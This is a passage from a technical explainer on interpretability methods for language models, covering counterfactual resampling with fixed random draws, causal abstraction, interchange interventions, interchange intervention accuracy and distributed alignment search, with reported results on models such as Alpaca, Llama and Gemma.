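Reusing the draw separates the effect of a change from the effect of chance. If the altered prompt had left the probability of blue at 0.6, the same draw would always have given the same answer, whereas separate draws for the two prompts would have given different answers 48% of the time.

Chatzi and colleagues tested this on longer texts. They gave 2,000 questions to each of two models with about 8 billion parameters, replaced one token in each answer and regenerated the rest. The new text was closer to the original when they reused the original random numbers than when they drew fresh ones. In a separate example, they renamed a story's heroine from Lyra to Maeve. With fresh random numbers, the plot diverged after a few words. With the original ones, both heroines searched for an island that grants a single wish, but Lyra ended up alone while Maeve was reunited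 with a lost love. Since only the name had changed, it must have altered the model's probabilities.

They also used the method to look for bias in invented census records. In records from Llama 3, men and women had the same median income, so the medians alone showed no bias. But when the researchers changed a fictional man's sex and kept the random numbers fixed, his income usually stayed the same or fell, while the reverse change usually left a woman's income the same or raised it.

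Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to changes inside the model, which makes their study more relevant to interpretability. They used MEMIT, a technique that edits a model's weights to change a fact, to change the Louvre's location in GPT-2 XL from Paris to Rome and, in a separate edit, the koala's home from Australia to New Zealand. They then had the original model continue 500 openings of random Wikipedia sentences and worked out what the edited model would have written with the same random numbers. The sentences were unrelated to the Louvre or koalas, so a perfectly targeted edit would have changed nothing. The MEMIT edits changed 10–15% of the text by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. That was the smallest change among the techniques they tested, which also included steering, where researchers shift a model's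 activations in a chosen direction, and further training to follow instructions.

The edits were also imprecise about the facts they were meant to change. In 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, the edited model would have written Rome in only 54.6% of cases. When the city did change, other details often changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became Pope Hadrian. Some of these changes may follow from "Rome" appearing earlier in the sentence, since each token affects the ones after it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the extra changes may reflect associations the model already had with the two cities, as well as side effects of the edit.

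This comparison would be hard to make with fresh draws, because even an unedited model would have written something different the second time. The researchers would have had to separate the effect of the edit from ordinary variation. With the same draws, the unedited model reproduces its text exactly, so any difference comes from the edit.

### Reasons to draw afresh

The main weakness of the Gumbel-max method is that other samplers produce the same probabilities on rungs one and two but different counterfactuals. A common sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random number. Suppose the probabilities of blue, red and green are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, an altered prompt changes them to 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and the model answered "blue" to the original prompt. If the sampler lists the tokens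 in the order blue, red, green, the answer under the altered prompt would certainly have been "blue". If the order is red, blue, green, the probability of "blue" is 25%. With Gumbel-max sampling, it is about 77%.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of Gumbel noise needs a justification. They show that if a model adds independent noise from one shared distribution to each token's score and picks the highest total, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities when there are more than two tokens. Their main argument for modelling choice this way is its long use in research on human decisions. Both groups also value a property called counterfactual stability, which means that a different token can replace the original only if the change multiplied its probability by a larger factor than the original's. In the first colour example, the altered prompt multiplies the probability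 of blue by 1.33 and the probability of red by 0.5, so "blue" could not have become "red". Other samplers also have this property, and Chatzi and colleagues accept that it may not suit every application.

Beckers objects that stability favors outputs close to the original. This makes it harder to explain an answer by finding a small change to the prompt that would have produced a very different answer. Fresh sampling has no such bias, and it works with commercial models whose samplers outsiders cannot inspect or replace.

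Beckers also has a theoretical argument. Real samplers run on deterministic computers and imitate randomness, sometimes using details such as the time of day. If we took these details literally, a model's answer to a different prompt could depend on when it was asked. Beckers prefers to treat the sampler as truly random, as its designers intend. This calls for a nondeterministic causal model, in which each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes, whereas Pearl's models use a function and separate noise. In a counterfactual, a variable keeps its actual value if all its direct causes keep theirs, and is drawn again otherwise. The prompt is a direct cause of every token in the answer, so any change to the prompt means drawing the whole answer again.

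Under this rule, keeping the prompt the same guarantees the same answer, but adding a comma makes the answer as uncertain as if the first conversation had never happened. Beckers accepts this odd consequence because, on this view, the actual answer shows only how the model responded to the actual prompt.

Beckers also offers a version of fresh sampling that adds stability by ruling out the unstable outcomes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In the two-token example, it gives "blue" with certainty when the actual answer was "blue" and with probability 0.8 when it was "red". The average over actual answers is 0.92, although the altered prompt produces "blue" only 80% of the time. Pearl's method avoids this mismatch because the inferred draws, averaged over all the actual answers, have the same distribution as the original draws.

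The choice between the methods depends partly on what a researcher knows about how the text was sampled. If the model ran with a Gumbel-max sampler and someone saved the sampler's state, Chatzi and colleagues' method recovers what that program would have written. If the sampler is unknown, the inferred draws are an assumption. Researchers can still use them to compare a model before and after an edit, but not to establish what would have happened in the original conversation.

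### Equal values, different meanings

With fresh sampling, the probability of "blue" under the altered prompt is 0.8 on all three rungs: among conversations that happen to use that prompt, when someone chooses it, and for a conversation that used the original prompt, had it used the altered one. Beckers calls this a collapse of the hierarchy but warns against concluding that the rungs mean the same thing. The first probability describes what happened in conversations with the altered prompt, and the third describes what might have happened in a conversation without it. Similarly, rerunning a deterministic network with a patch gives the value of the counterfactual, but the counterfactual claim is about the original run.

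Beckers addresses changes to the prompt and leaves changes to a model's internals for future work. Researchers who patch activations can often avoid the dispute about sampling by recording the model's probabilities, as in causal tracing. This is harder for long answers, where every sampled token becomes part of the input for the next one. To say whether a patch would have changed a whole answer, a researcher has to either keep the original random draws or make new ones, and should report which they did.

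## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

A rerun shows what one change would have done on one input. Saying that the network in the running example checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the results is a much broader claim, because it describes the network's steps on every input. Correct answers can't establish that claim. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that a person and a language model can do equally well on a test by completely different means, so test scores are weak evidence about mechanisms.

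The running example has a rival explanation of this kind. If the inputs are zeros and ones, a crossed algorithm also works. It checks whether the first number equals the third and whether the second equals the fourth, then answers "alike" if the two checks agree. On 0, 1, 1, 0, the numbers are unequal in both checks, so the answer is "alike", which is right because the numbers within each pair are also unequal. The crossed algorithm gives the same answer as the pair algorithm on all 16 possible inputs.

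Both algorithms are small causal models. The pair algorithm has seven variables: four inputs, an answer, and two intermediate variables, E1 and E2, which record whether the first and second pairs are equal. The network is also a causal model, with thirteen variables. Whether it implements the pair algorithm depends on how the two models are related, and causal abstraction defines that relation exactly.

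### Summaries that lose the causes

A simpler causal model may omit details it needs to predict the effects of interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives an example from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but the total combines LDL, which raises the risk, with HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise total cholesterol by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, if one raises mainly LDL and the other mainly HDL. As a result, trials contradicted each other, and no causal model with total cholesterol as its only cause could have been consistent with all of them.

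Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona had already studied abstraction as clustering many small variables into a few large ones. Rubenstein and colleagues proposed exact transformation, a general test for whether a simpler model is consistent with a detailed one. The version below, which leaves out probabilities, is the one Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use for neural networks.

### Two maps and one equation

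Let L be the detailed, low-level model (the network) and H the simpler, high-level one (the algorithm). H is an exact transformation of L under the maps τ and ω if

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. The symbols have these meanings:

- i is an intervention on the network. Choosing the input counts as part of it, so i might set the input to 1, 1, 2, 0 and also set h1 to 2.
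- Run(L, i) is the complete list of values that the network's variables take with i in place.
- τ (tau) translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm.
- ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.
- Run(H, ω(i)) is the complete list of values that the algorithm's variables take under the translated intervention.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the equation as two ways to get the same result. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. If the results differ for some intervention, the algorithm incorrectly predicts that intervention's effect.

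The maps may leave out some network states and interventions, but every state of the algorithm and every intervention considered on it must have a counterpart in the network. ω must also preserve order, so if one network intervention extends another by setting more variables, its translation must extend the other's translation or equal it.

Many interventions on a network have no counterpart in the higher-level causal model. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with an election in which 99 voters fall into three groups, and a simpler model that replaces the individual votes with each group's total. An intervention on advertising makes sense in both models, but forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no obvious counterpart in the simpler one, because it doesn't fix the total for that voter's group.

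They also show that exact transformation is too permissive when researchers can choose ω freely. Suppose X1 determines X2 in one model, and the only interventions considered set X1. In a second model, X1 and X2 are unconnected, and the only interventions considered set both to the same value. If ω pairs "set X1 to 0" with "set both to 0", and likewise for 1, the results always match. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, although X1 causes X2 only in the first.

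Beckers and Halpern fix this by deriving ω from τ. A low-level intervention translates into a high-level one only if τ maps the states compatible with the first onto exactly the states compatible with the second. Setting X1 to 0 allows X2 to be 0 or 1, whereas setting both to 0 allows X2 to be only 0, so the pairing is no longer allowed.

### Constructive abstraction

The simplest way to build τ is to give each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons. The groups can't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none. Each group has a map from its neurons' values to the value of its variable, and together these maps make up τ. They also determine ω, which covers interventions that set whole groups. If the equation holds, H is a constructive abstraction of L.

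Geiger, Harding and Icard give this matching for the running example:

| Algorithm's variable | Neurons | How to read its value |
|---|---|---|
| Four inputs | x1, x2, x3, x4 | Unchanged |
| E1 (first pair equal) | h1, h2 | Equal if both are 0, unequal if one is above 0 |
| E2 (second pair equal) | h3, h4 | Equal if both are 0, unequal if one is above 0 |
| Answer | y | "Alike" if 0, "not alike" if above 0 |
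| None | k1, k2, k3, k4 | – |

According to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, any such matching amounts to three operations. In this example, the first drops k1 to k4 and connects the h neurons directly to y. The second merges h1 and h2 into one variable, and h3 and h4 into another. The third merges values, so that a gap of 2 and a gap of 7 both become "unequal". The cholesterol model fails at the third operation because it merges states that have different effects.

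The maps for E1 and E2 don't cover every possible pair of numbers. Geiger, Harding and Icard write the map for E1 as a test of whether h1 equals h2, which works in every unmodified run because at most one of the two is above 0. If an intervention set both to 1, the test would return "equal", but the next layer would receive a total of 2 and process the pair as unequal, so the equation would fail. They therefore limit the claim to interventions whose values the network can produce from some input.

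### Interchange interventions

The definition doesn't specify how to choose interventions that respect this limit. An interchange intervention respects it by taking its values from a second run. The researcher runs the algorithm on a base input, but sets one of its variables to the value it has on a source input. The researcher then does the same in the network with the matching group of neurons, and compares the two outputs.

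In the network, an interchange intervention is a form of activation patching. Ordinary patching shows whether the output changes, while an interchange intervention also tests whether it changes to the value computed by the algorithm.

For the running example, take 1, 1, 2, 0 as the base and 3, 1, 0, 0 as the source, and swap the first pair's variables:

| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y | Network's answer | E1 | E2 | Algorithm's answer |
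|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0.02 | Not alike | Equal | Unequal | Not alike |
| Source | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.02 | Not alike | Unequal | Equal | Not alike |
| Base, with h1, h2 and E1 from source | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0 | Alike | Unequal | Unequal | Alike |

In the last row, the network's answer changes to "alike", as the algorithm predicts. Neither original run gave that answer, so the swap can't have worked by copying a finished answer from the source. The swap moved the information that the first pair is unequal, and the network combined this with what it had computed about the second pair.

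The crossed algorithm fails this kind of test. Let the base be 0, 0, 0, 0 and the source 0, 0, 1, 1. In the base, the first number equals the third and the second equals the fourth, but in the source the first differs from the third. Giving the first check its source value therefore changes the crossed algorithm's answer to "not alike". In the network, all eight hidden neurons are 0 in both runs, because the two numbers in each pair are equal in both inputs. Copying any of these neurons changes nothing, so the network still answers "alike". This one interchange rules out the crossed algorithm, whichever hidden neurons a researcher matches to its first check.

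Failures are usually less conclusive than this, because an interchange tests an algorithm together with a particular choice of neurons. A mismatch may mean only that the researcher picked the wrong neurons.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the method to trained networks. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using artificial sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". The correct answers came from a tree-shaped algorithm that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase, so the researchers could look for each comparison inside a network. A model based on BERT, an early language model from Google, got 88% of the answers right, and an older kind of network got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT model partly followed the algorithm's structure, while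 the other network didn't.

### Abstraction after translation

Constructive abstraction requires each variable to have its own neurons, but a network can compute the right quantities without meeting this requirement. Suppose a layer has two units, m1 and m2, where m1 holds the sum of the first and second pairs' gaps and m2 holds the first gap minus the second. For the base input (1, 1, 2, 0), the gaps are 0 and 2, so m1 is 2 and m2 is −2. For the source input (3, 1, 0, 0), the gaps are 2 and 0, so both units are 2.

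Copying m1 from the source changes nothing, because it is 2 in both runs. Copying m2 reproduces the whole source state, including the second pair. Neither unit stands for one pair, but the layer contains both gaps in full:

- first gap = (m1 + m2) / 2
- second gap = (m1 − m2) / 2

An invertible function that re-describes activations, like this one, is called an alignment map. We take the first gap from the source (2), keep the second gap from the base (2), and convert back to get m1 = 4 and m2 = 0. We then run the rest of the network from those values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention.

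An algorithm is an abstraction of a network after translation if some permitted alignment map turns the network into one that has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as the definition of when a network implements an algorithm. In trained networks, researchers usually have to learn the map from data.

The definition depends heavily on which maps it permits. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that computes the whole answer in one step from the four inputs and passes it to the output. A separate variable, D, records whether the first pair is equal, but nothing uses it. An invertible map can re-describe this circuit as exactly the pair algorithm, even though the circuit doesn't seem to follow it. The map keeps D and replaces the answer with a new variable that records whether D agrees with the answer. D agrees with the answer exactly when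 the second pair is equal, so the new variable supplies the other comparison that the pair algorithm needs.

The re-description makes interventions more complicated. To set the first pair to "unequal" in the re-described circuit, a researcher has to set D in the original and also rewrite the function that computes the answer so that it depends only on the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, because these operations give perfect control over it, but they doubt that this explains much. If the maps are unrestricted, then under mild conditions any network matches any algorithm that solves the same task.

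### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers measure how close they come. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). IIA is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The table below shows how two ways of matching E1 to neurons perform on four interchanges. One way copies h1 and h2, and the other copies only h1.

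| Base | Source | Algorithm's answer | Network, h1 and h2 copied | Network, only h1 copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | Alike | Alike | Alike |
| 1, 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 0, 0 | Alike | Alike | Not alike |
| 1, 1, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | Not alike | Not alike | Not alike |
| 1, 4, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | Alike | Alike | Not alike |

Copying both neurons makes the network's output match the algorithm's in all four rows, for an IIA of 100%. Copying only h1 does so in two rows, for an IIA of 50%. It fails in the second row because the source's gap is in h2, which is not copied, and in the fourth because the base's gap remains in h2.

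IIA measures more than whether a network's answers are correct. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. If they differ, a network can classify both correctly and still give the wrong output after the swap. In the running example, the network correctly classifies the base 5, 5, 0, 1 and the source 200, 0, 0, 0 as "not alike". Swapping the first pair's neurons makes the gaps 200 and 1, which are too unequal for the network's weights to handle, so the network outputs "not alike" where the algorithm outputs "alike". A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab reports that trained networks can also have perfect accuracy on a task but imperfect IIA, and describes their solutions as unsystematic with respect to the algorithm.

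### What an accuracy figure leaves out

IIA is an average over the interchanges the researcher chose. If the first number is larger than the second in every source tested, copying only h1 scores 100%, because the gap is always in h1. The researcher would conclude that h1 alone encodes whether the first pair is equal. Testing sources with a larger second number would reveal the mistake.

An average also doesn't show where the errors are. With random digits from 0 to 9 as inputs, copying only h1 gives an IIA of 71%. The output is always right when the source's first number is larger than its second, but only 45% of the time when the second is larger. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that an earlier definition of approximate abstraction, by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, uses the largest error instead of an average. The largest error would suit a safety case in which a single failure matters,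 but it doesn't show whether failures are common. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues let the user decide which to use, as well as which interventions to include and how to measure a mismatch.

A useless match's score depends on the task. Suppose a researcher matches E1 to a unit that has no effect on the output. The network then keeps its original answer after every swap, which counts as a success whenever the algorithm's answer also stays the same. The table gives each match's IIA over all pairs of inputs and over only the pairs where the swap changes the algorithm's answer.

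| Match for E1 | Inputs of 0 and 1 | Random digits | Only where the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| h1 alone | 69% | 71% | 50% |
| A unit with no effect | 50% | 82% | 0% |

On random digits, the useless unit scores higher than h1, which does half of the computation. Nine out of ten random pairs are unequal, so a swap usually replaces one unequal pair with another and the answer should stay the same. A useless unit scores much lower in tasks with many possible answers. Geiger, Lu and colleagues use the example of a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. If the numbers are random digits and the researcher matches the intermediate sum to a useless unit, IIA is only 6.7%, the chance that two random pairs of digits have the same sum. An IIA of 80% would be strong evidence in that task, but it is lower than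 the useless unit's score in the task with the pairs. Researchers should therefore report the score of a useless unit next to their own, or test only swaps that should change the answer.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces activations throughout the network with values from other inputs, chosen so that the answer should not change. If the hypothesis says that a part encodes one of the algorithm's variables, its replacement comes from a random input on which that variable has the same value. Connections that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get values from any random input. With the base 1, 1, 2, 0, for example, h1 and h2 could come from 4, 4, 0, 7, whose first pair is also equal, and h3 and h4 from 9, 2, 5, 1, whose second pair is also unequal. The answer should remain "not alike". The score is the share of performance that remains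 after these replacements.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose the replacements and never intervenes on it, so it doesn't match interventions on the algorithm's variables with interventions on the network. In their framework, it tests a simpler high-level model whose three variables are the input, the output, and a switch for whether scrubbing is on.

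### The rung and the scope of the claim

Causal abstraction is on rung two, since it compares what two models do under interventions. In Rubenstein and colleagues' original version, the models have to agree only on the probabilities that each intervention produces, not on individual cases. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines counterfactual abstraction separately, and only that definition requires further assumptions about the kind of causal model. In a deterministic network, though, each interchange also shows a counterfactual, namely what the base run would have produced with the swapped-in values. Any rerun on a fixed input likewise gives a counterfactual about the original run.

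Abstraction is a stronger claim than the result of a single patch because it covers every intervention in a stated class. One mismatch refutes it, but successful tests establish it only if they cover the whole class. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues tested every intervention in the class for their larger version of the running example, which takes three shapes as input. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one variable and 531,441 for swapping both variables from two different sources. Their code confirms the match on all of them.

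With digits as inputs, there are 100 million combinations for E1 alone, but we can use the weights to check the claim without running them. After any swap, y depends only on the source's first gap and the base's second gap. For gaps between 0 and 9, y is above 0 exactly when one gap is 0 and the other isn't, so the network always agrees with the pair algorithm. If the class also includes numbers as large as 200, the claim is false, as the interchange with gaps of 200 and 1 showed. For a large trained network, researchers have neither a complete list of interchanges nor a short proof from the weights. They have to rely on a sample of interchanges, and they first have to find out which activations to swap.

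## Finding an algorithm's variables in trained networks

In the running example, each pair of inputs has its own neurons by design, so we knew which activations to swap. Training doesn't assign neurons this way, because it rewards a network for its outputs, not for keeping variables separate. Researchers such as Paul Smolensky argued in the 1980s that a concept in a network is a pattern across many neurons and that each neuron takes part in many patterns.

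Even if every variable had its own group of neurons, finding the group would be hard. A layer of 16 neurons has 65,535 possible groups, and the layers of large models have thousands of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which addresses both problems. DAS learns a rotation from data and uses it as the alignment map.

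The layer with units m1 (the sum of the two pairs' gaps) and m2 (the first gap minus the second) illustrates what DAS looks for. If we try to match E1, whether the first pair is equal, on inputs of zeros and ones, copying only m1 or only m2 from the source gives an IIA of 50%, no better than copying a unit with no effect.

We can copy the part of the activations that lies along a direction between the m1 and m2 axes, instead of copying a unit. At 30 degrees from the m1 axis, IIA is 62.5%. At 45 degrees it is 100%, because that direction measures m1 + m2, which is twice the first gap.

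### How the search works

With two units, we could try every angle. A layer with thousands of units has far too many directions for that, so DAS uses gradient descent, the method that trains networks:

1. Write down an algorithm for the task and pick one of its variables.
2. Choose a layer of the network and a number k, the size of the subspace (the set of directions to swap).
3. Draw pairs of base and source inputs, and record the algorithm's answer after an interchange on each pair.
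4. Start with k random directions at right angles to each other. Swap the activations along these directions from the source run into the base run, and let the rest of the network compute.
5. Adjust the directions to make the network more likely to give the algorithm's answer, and repeat. The network's weights and the algorithm never change.
6. Measure IIA on pairs that the search did not use.

If h_b and h_s are the layer's activations on the base and the source, the swap in step 4 produces

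h* = h_b + R Rᵀ(h_s − h_b).

R is a matrix with k columns, one for each direction. Rᵀ(h_s − h_b) is the difference between the two runs along those directions, and multiplying by R turns it back into a change in activations. The part of the activation at right angles to the k directions keeps its base value.

Step 5 minimises the loss

L(R) = −Σ log p(a(b, s) | b, h*),

where the sum runs over the training pairs, a(b, s) is the algorithm's answer after its interchange, and p is the probability the network gives that answer after the swap. The loss is 0 if the network always gives the algorithm's answer with certainty. DAS can't maximise IIA directly, because a tiny turn of the directions usually changes no answers and so doesn't show which way to turn. The probabilities change smoothly.

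Unlike a probe, DAS gains nothing from information that the network never uses, since swapping it leaves the output unchanged.

### What neuron search missed

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tested DAS on the task from the running example, using three-layer networks that had learned it from data and answered perfectly. Each object was a random vector. They compared DAS with a brute-force search over groups of neighbouring neurons, and with the neuron grouping closest to the rotation that DAS had learned. The table gives the best IIA each method found in the first layer for each of three algorithms that solve the task.

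| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | DAS | Closest neuron grouping | Brute-force neuron search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 99% | 60% | 64% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 46% | 50% |

A researcher who used only the neuron search would have concluded that the network doesn't compare the pairs. DAS found both comparisons, and its low score for the third algorithm shows that DAS could not make every hypothesis fit. The score for the two comparisons fell to about 50% by the last layer, which suggests that the network had already combined them. The scores are the best of three runs and come from the pairs used to train the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high.

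A subspace can score perfectly for a variable without storing that variable directly. In a second experiment, a version of BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for whether the first word entails the second. But when the researchers learned another rotation inside that subspace, they isolated the identity of an individual word with an IIA of 97% to 98%. The subspace therefore held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of only about 51%, so that network had apparently computed the equality and discarded the identities of the objects.

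Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS failed on small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. With enough random structure to search, DAS can find directions that happen to change the output in the right way. Language models have very large layers, so researchers need to check for this each time.

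### Price comparisons in Alpaca

DAS also requires the researcher to guess k. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate i gets a weight between 0 and 1:

weight of i = sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β).

The sigmoid is a smooth step from 0 to 1, so the weight is near 1 between the boundaries b₁ and b₂ and near 0 outside them. The swap mixes source and base values in proportion to the weights, which lets gradient descent move the boundaries. During training, β shrinks towards 0, which sharpens the steps until each coordinate is either fully swapped or left unchanged.

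They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, and then stated a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote down four algorithms that solve the task and searched for the variables of each at seven layers and a range of positions in the prompt. The table shows the best IIA across these layers and positions, next to the approximate score of a random rotation.

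| Algorithm's intermediate variables | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | 60% |
| The two limits, stored together as one interval | 72% | 60% |

Alpaca makes errors and the algorithms don't, which lowers these scores. Given those errors, the two algorithms that check limits fit about as well as they could, while the other two do little better than a random rotation. The two successful algorithms are compatible, because both check the lower limit. Each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the layer's dimensions.

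Wu and colleagues then tested whether the match held on new prompts. They learned a rotation for the lower limit using only prompts with the range $5.49 to $8.49. Its IIA was 94% on those prompts and 95% on prompts with the range $2.51 to $5.51. For the algorithm with both checks, IIA fell from 86% to 83% both when they put unrelated text before the instruction and when they had Alpaca answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". With "True" or "False", the match failed mainly in the top layers at the final position, where the model was already preparing the particular word to output.

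On a LLaMA model with random weights, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69%, close to the 66% that comes from always giving the most common answer. The random model's IIA fell to 0% on every test with new prompts. The transfer results are therefore better evidence than the original 86% and 90% that the variables are in Alpaca rather than created by the search.

### DAS against other ways of describing a layer

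In a second part of the 2025 MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues compared several ways to look for a variable in a layer. DAS learned its directions from the algorithm's predictions. The other methods started from a fixed description of the layer and used those predictions only to select parts of it. One selected from the layer's original coordinates, labeled neurons in the table, and another from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The simplest method swapped the whole layer at one position. The scores in the table are IIA at the best layer.

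| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer to a science question, Gemma-2 | 88% | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 85% | 71% | 72% | 62% |
| Country of a city, Llama 3.1 | 64% | 59% | 57% | 53% |
| Carried one in addition, Llama 3.1 | 65% | 58% | 55% | 45% |
| Carried one in addition, Gemma-2 | 35% | 43% | 44% | 35% |

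DAS did best on most variables, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because it was the only method that could build directions for the variable in question. They treat its performance as an upper bound for methods that can't do this. Comparing neurons with autoencoder features is fairer, because both methods only select from existing units. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to get units that are easier to interpret than neurons, but here the autoencoder features were generally no better for locating a known variable.

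The city tasks are hard because a swap has to change one fact and leave the others alone. If a researcher replaces Paris's continent with another city's, the model should output the new continent but still give French as the language spoken in Paris. Half of the tests check the swapped fact and half check a different one, so swapping the whole layer fails many of them.

In Gemma-2, all the methods performed at chance on the carried 1, including the autoencoder at 44% and DAS at 35%. In the follow-up competition that Arad and colleagues describe, one team added a nonlinear step to DAS and raised the score for a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 64% to 79%, but the score for the carried 1 stayed at 65%.

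### Months, drinks and larger models

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, began by applying DAS to Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Immediately before the MLP in layer 18, DAS could isolate the starting month and the number of months to add, each with an IIA above 95%. Swapping in the representation of October from another prompt made the model answer "two months after April" with December. After that MLP, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and the answer could now be swapped. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in that MLP.

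These results show where the addition happens but not how. DAS gave very similar results for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, which suggested that all four tasks share one mechanism. To test this, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between tasks. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, which is two months after December. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a sum made the model output 14. Swaps in this direction gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and never produced a month. The model apparently adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 to a month, rather than moving around the circle on which language models represent the months.

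Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, also applied interchange interventions to much larger models, with up to 405 billion parameters. They used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one of the characters believes. In their algorithm, the model first works out whether the answer is the first or the second drink in the story and then looks up which drink that was.

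In one test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the answer to the base story was coffee and the answer to the source story was tea. Swapping only the position should make the model look up the other drink in the base story, which was beer. When the researchers swapped activations in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which it had not answered in either original run. From layer 56 on, the same swap produced "tea", so by then the model had already looked up the drink. The researchers found the relevant subspaces by selecting from a fixed set of directions, without learning a rotation. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had originally answered correctly.

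### When no single algorithm fits

Because IIA is an average, a score of 70% doesn't show which inputs an algorithm describes well. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, met this problem in a version of GPT-2 small they had trained to add three numbers. Up to layer 4, DAS could find each number separately, and at layer 11 it could find only the total. In the layers between, the best algorithm with a partial sum was the one that added the first two numbers first, but none fitted perfectly. The network seemed to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

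They therefore let different algorithms describe different inputs. Their method needs a set of candidate algorithms, each already matched to a subspace by DAS, and a minimum IIA:

1. For each candidate, run interchanges in both directions between every two inputs, and record how many succeed.
2. Rank the inputs by how often their interchanges succeed, and add them to a group in that order for as long as the group's IIA stays above the minimum.
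3. Keep the candidate with the largest group and assign that group to it.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no candidate can take any more.

Any inputs still unassigned at the end go to a trivial algorithm that computes the answer in one step. This algorithm fits perfectly but doesn't explain how the network works. Coverage is the share of inputs assigned to a more informative algorithm, and it generally falls as the minimum IIA rises.

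On a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, they required an IIA of 100% at layer 10. Single algorithms covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they lowered the minimum to 80%, every single algorithm covered all the inputs, so combining algorithms did not increase coverage. The method sorted the inputs using the same interchanges it was scored on, which makes high coverage easier. It also only lists which inputs go with which algorithm, without explaining why the network would treat those inputs differently.

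Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for that explanation by examining what the well-described inputs have in common. They tested whether Gemma-2-2B answers questions like "Who filled a cup?" by storing the position of the right person in a list of ten. This hypothesis held for the first three positions and the last one, but not for the six in between. A possible reason, according to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), is that models also use two other mechanisms to retrieve such items, one based on the words in the question and one that points directly to the answer.

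For some groups of inputs, a high IIA is weak evidence that a subspace encodes the variable. Li and colleagues also searched for the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B and got an IIA of only 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Cities within each group share a language, so swapping that variable between them should change nothing, and a subspace with no effect would also get a high IIA.

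### What a search can't settle

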